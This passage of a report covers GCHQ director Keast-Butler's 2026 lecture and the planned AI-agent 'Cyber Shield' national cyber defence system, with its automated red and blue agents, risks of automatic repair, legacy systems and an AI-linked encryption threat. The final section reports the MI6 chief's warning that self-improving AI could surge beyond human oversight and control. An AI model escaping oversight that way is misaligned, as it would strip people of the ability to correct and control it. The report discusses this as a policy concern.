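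The government has been more open about other arrangements with the same industry. It announced £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, which is not a GCHQ project. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies' share is credits and access to models, not cash. GCHQ's usual case for secrecy covers technical details. Withholding the names of its partners is harder to justify, because the NCSC advises the public on the risks of frontier AI and readers cannot tell whether GCHQ depends on the companies concerned.

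## 2026: the Bletchley Park lecture and the plan for Cyber Shield

Keast-Butler gave the first GCHQ Annual Lecture on 27 May 2026 at Bletchley Park, the agency's wartime home. Much of the lecture was about Russia, alliances and GCHQ's history, but it also included her fullest public argument about AI. She announced that GCHQ had drawn up a "blueprint" for a national defence system built on AI agents. The system, now called Cyber Shield, was still a plan in December 2026.

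### Her argument about AI

She said the latest frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technologies that society relies on every day. One flaw in a widely used piece of software can expose thousands of organisations at once, and a model that finds it will help whoever is running the model. In 2024 most of her examples were crimes such as phishing and fraud, in which AI helps criminals deceive people. The 2026 claim is more serious because a careful employee can ignore a phishing email but can do nothing about a flaw in the software they use.

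She cited no case, but the AI Security Institute's tests that April support her claim, as Claude Mythos Preview completed most of the expert-level hacking exercises. Later events support it too. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in December that defenders had spent recent weeks racing to patch flaws that AI had discovered.

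Keast-Butler said there was "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data. She said China was now a "tech superpower" with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities, and that it understood data had become a strategic asset because AI could extract new value from it. She did not say how large the allies' lead was or when the window would close. The institute's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months gives a rough idea of the lead, since one of those models, Kimi K3, is Chinese. But the estimate covers only cyber ability and leaves out any models that Chinese developers keep private.

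Keast-Butler spoke only briefly about war. She said conflicts "from Ukraine to Iran" were becoming more data-driven, AI-enabled and automated, but did not describe any weapons or operations.

She was more forthcoming about GCHQ, whose staff already had language models by 2025. She said the agency was now putting frontier AI deeper into its operations to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks", which presumably means finding the few relevant items in large amounts of intercepted data. She gave no figures for speed or accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models help.

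Keast-Butler advised making cyber security "ten times more urgent". Among other steps, she wanted companies to build security into new technologies and protect their supply chains, and she asked the public to replace passwords with passkeys. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the user's device. It works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture it, even if a convincing AI-written email leads the user there.

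She said that everything GCHQ does is "legal, responsible and proportionate", and that it uses AI "responsibly and ethically". She described no rule or test behind either assurance. A watchdog's finding in October 2026 about lost storage devices is relevant to how carefully GCHQ looks after data, but does not concern AI.

### "Unstoppable force" and "weaponised"

Press coverage made the lecture sound slightly more alarming than it was. The Independent's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* (2026) combines two separate sentences in its headline. In the text that ThePrint published, Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and added that it was also a force with risks. She mentioned a duty to "harness and secure it for good" only afterwards, when speaking of AI's growing autonomy. The headline summarises her remarks fairly, although it leaves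 out the opportunity.

The word "weaponised" comes from a much earlier passage, in which she said technology companies were releasing AI-driven innovations at a remarkable pace "as algorithms are weaponised often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". FutureScot later reported this as a warning about "AI algorithms". That is probably what she meant, but she did not say whose algorithms they were or who was using them. Anyone who puts the two phrases together could wrongly conclude that she had called AI an unstoppable weapon.

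The vagueness of the "weaponised" sentence matters because Keast-Butler was otherwise blunt about states. She said Russia was scaling up daily "hybrid activity" against Britain and Europe, meaning hostile acts short of open war, and was targeting infrastructure, elections and supply chains. She attributed no particular use of AI to Russia, although the NCSC's 2025 review had linked AI to state-backed groups.

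Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, spoke at RUSI the following month, and RUSI's headline attributed 75% of cyber attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. Keast-Butler gave no comparable figure. In 2025, a RUSI speaker had said that cybercrime was doing Britain more harm than any hostile state. Both claims may be right despite the tension between them, because criminals go where they can extract money, often from ordinary companies, whereas a hostile government has more reason to get inside a power or water network. The 75% figure covers only who was behind the attacks, so it doesn't show how many involved AI.

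### How Cyber Shield would work

Security teams have long split exercises between a "red team", which attacks a network to find its weaknesses, and a "blue team", which defends it. Cyber Shield would give both jobs to AI agents. The Record reports that the agents would operate across critical national infrastructure under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

If a water company joined, a red agent would probe its network as an intruder would and might find that a remote-login server was running out-of-date software. A blue agent would then install the update, or block access to the server until someone could. If an attacker got in first, the blue agent would try to detect the intrusion and cut off the affected machines. It could also warn agents at other companies, which would check for the same weakness. All of this would happen at what officials call "machine speed", faster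 than human analysts could work.

The NCSC said the system would need six core functions. They include:

- AI that is reliable enough to use on live systems at scale, and whose decisions people can understand;
- "federated" agents, which each organisation controls but which can communicate securely and take part in national operations;
- agents that find and deal with weaknesses on their own, in numbers that people could not handle;
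- detection and response based on information that organisations share in real time;
- automated scanning of British networks.

The first four come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* and the last from The Record. Scanning is the most mature. The NCSC has scanned internet-facing systems in Britain for common weaknesses since 2022, though scanning a system from outside is much easier than repairing it from within. FutureScot reports that some of the six functions still need research.

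Government teams have at least tested part of the third. *When AI leaves the lab*, a government account of trials with frontier models, reports that the models worked best when each had a narrow task inside a larger, structured process. This let teams examine more code while limiting false alarms and invented findings, and a human expert stayed involved in anything important. The choice of model mattered less, because many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Cyber Shield could therefore probably do some of its work without the newest American model, though attackers could do the same.

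Cyber Shield could also make the UK dependent on foreign AI companies. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes it as a "sovereign" capability, yet the government wants frontier AI companies as partners, and the best-known ones are American. At Bletchley Park, Keast-Butler had said in general terms that sovereignty need not mean "made in the UK", provided the country manages its supply chains and dependencies and has assured access to its data. By that standard, the government would also need to know that neither a supplier nor the supplier's own government could switch off the models that the agents run on. The White House's hold on pre-release testing in autumn 2026 suggests that this risk is real.

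### The risks of automatic repair

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) make the case for defensive AI in a joint post. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: making systems harder to break into, improving the detection and investigation of threats, and automating the response. The third carries the most risk because the software takes action as well as giving advice.

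A blue agent that disconnected a machine because of a false alarm could stop a hospital's bookings or a factory's production line. A faulty fix can do even more damage. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. AI did not cause the crash, but the incident shows how quickly one bad change can spread when many organisations accept it automatically. Red agents could also cause damage, since some old industrial equipment fails when software probes it. Attackers would also have good reason to hijack any agent with permission to change a network.

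Conventus Law reports that the agents would start by identifying weaknesses and threats, and move on to automated repair later. This order is sensible, because a wrong finding does little harm until someone acts on it. It also partly answers the question Keast-Butler asked in October 2025 about where a person must stay in the loop. But even if owners stay in control, they must still choose between having staff approve every repair, which may take longer than an attack at night, and accepting the risk of a bad automated fix.

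### Dates and progress

Dan Jarvis, then Security Minister, outlined the idea of a national cyber shield in April 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the project was first previewed publicly at CYBERUK that month. Keast-Butler gave her lecture in May. On 7 July the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the plan and invited infrastructure operators, academics, AI companies and security firms to help develop it.

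The text of Keast-Butler's lecture gives no date for the system, and the July plan gave no timeline, but many accounts say it should be running within five years. That target appears in The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026), published the day after the lecture, and Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* attributes it to Keast-Butler herself. Officials may have given the figure to journalists separately. It is best treated as a hope rather than a commitment she made.

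Even as a hope, finishing Cyber Shield by May 2031, five years after the lecture, looks slow. The Record reports that GCHQ thought AI would probably transform both attack and defence fundamentally within months, and in November 2026 the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Cyber Shield will help with those attacks only if useful parts of it are ready well before the whole. According to SecurityWeek, the NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack run from start to finish on real systems. By December OpenAI's models had run one on the institute's simulated network, which had no defenders.

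GCHQ and the NCSC do not appear to have announced a working version, a budget or a list of partners since July. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the science department, one of the two sponsors, is now part of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. CPO Magazine found the description of the system rather vague, perhaps because the project was still asking outsiders how to build it.

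The Independent reported that Cyber Shield aims to make hacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover dramatically less likely. But carmakers may have to wait, because the NCSC plans to work with government and infrastructure operators first.

### Old computers

The security specialists quoted by Computer Weekly thought the plan could improve defences across the country but expected difficulties. One serious difficulty is the age of the government's own technology. In *Government cyber resilience*, published in January 2025, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported that departments were using at least 228 "legacy" systems in March 2024. Such systems are outdated and hard to maintain, often because the maker no longer supports them. The government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack.

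No security fix exists for many such systems. A red agent could find a vulnerability in one, but a blue agent would have no patch to install. It could only restrict access, perhaps cutting off a service that people need, or monitor the system closely, which might not catch an intruder. Better agents would therefore find more problems without fixing them. AI might help engineers rewrite old software, but that is a separate project from defending it.

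The NCSC acknowledged "significant delivery challenges" when it published the plan, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and in November it called for urgent investment in resilience. This is a reasonable reply, but Cyber Shield's success then depends on departments finding money to replace equipment that still works.

AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that some services were still offline a week after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack "AI-enabled". The article does not explain what AI did, or whether old systems made the damage worse.

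### Encryption in December 2026

Keast-Butler had also discussed encryption at Bletchley Park, but in the part of the lecture about quantum computers, which could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. She said that once they were operational, they would be able to break the encryption that protects secrets today. She urged businesses to meet the NCSC's timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that experts believe a quantum computer could not solve in a useful time. She did not suggest that AI might weaken encryption before quantum computers could.

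On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems "currently in use". Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the next day that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The discovery was separate from a paper Anthropic had published that Monday on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer, post-quantum standards. Whitehouse did not identify the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat, expected the problem to remain a matter for national security, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The Prime Minister's office also considered the danger neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption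 threat*).

The new threat does not clearly prove her lecture wrong, because Whitehouse would not say whether it involves quantum computers. AI may have made a future quantum attack easier without removing the need for a quantum computer. Her practical advice also holds up. The NSA responded by telling operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a move she had asked businesses to begin. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection.

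Her view of which threat would come first has aged less well. She treated AI as the present problem and broken encryption as one that lay "just round the corner" with quantum computing. The NCSC says in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to. It has nevertheless kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse insisted that its dates "aren't optional". Keeping the date is defensible if the weakness is hard to exploit. But an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists, so if secrets must last decades, every year of delay puts more of them at risk.

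Keast-Butler does not appear to have commented on the discovery. *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quotes her on 2 December, the day of the American warning, but only about Chichester's move from the NCSC. She said the new post would let GCHQ's most senior technical expert shape the direction of its technology work.

### Two "spy chiefs" on AI's autonomy

Three days later Metreweli spoke about AI at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. The headlines of ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) and AsiaOne's report call her only "British spy chief". The Independent had called Keast-Butler "spy chief" in May, so a reader who searches for either woman's views can easily find the other's instead.

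Their positions differ most on autonomy. Keast-Butler said in May that as AI became more autonomous, people had "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". Metreweli spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. She wanted mechanisms to ensure that AI's capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". She also urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions.

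Keast-Butler's wording is compatible with that fear but does not express it. Someone can secure a technology against thieves and hostile states without thinking that it might escape its owners' control. The six months between the speeches may explain part of the difference, since Metreweli spoke in the same week that Burnham warned of AI outrunning human control. Their jobs may also explain some of it. GCHQ protects computer networks, and Keast-Butler described AI chiefly as something that attackers and defenders use on them. Metreweli discussed cyber attacks alongside chemical, biological and autonomous weapons.
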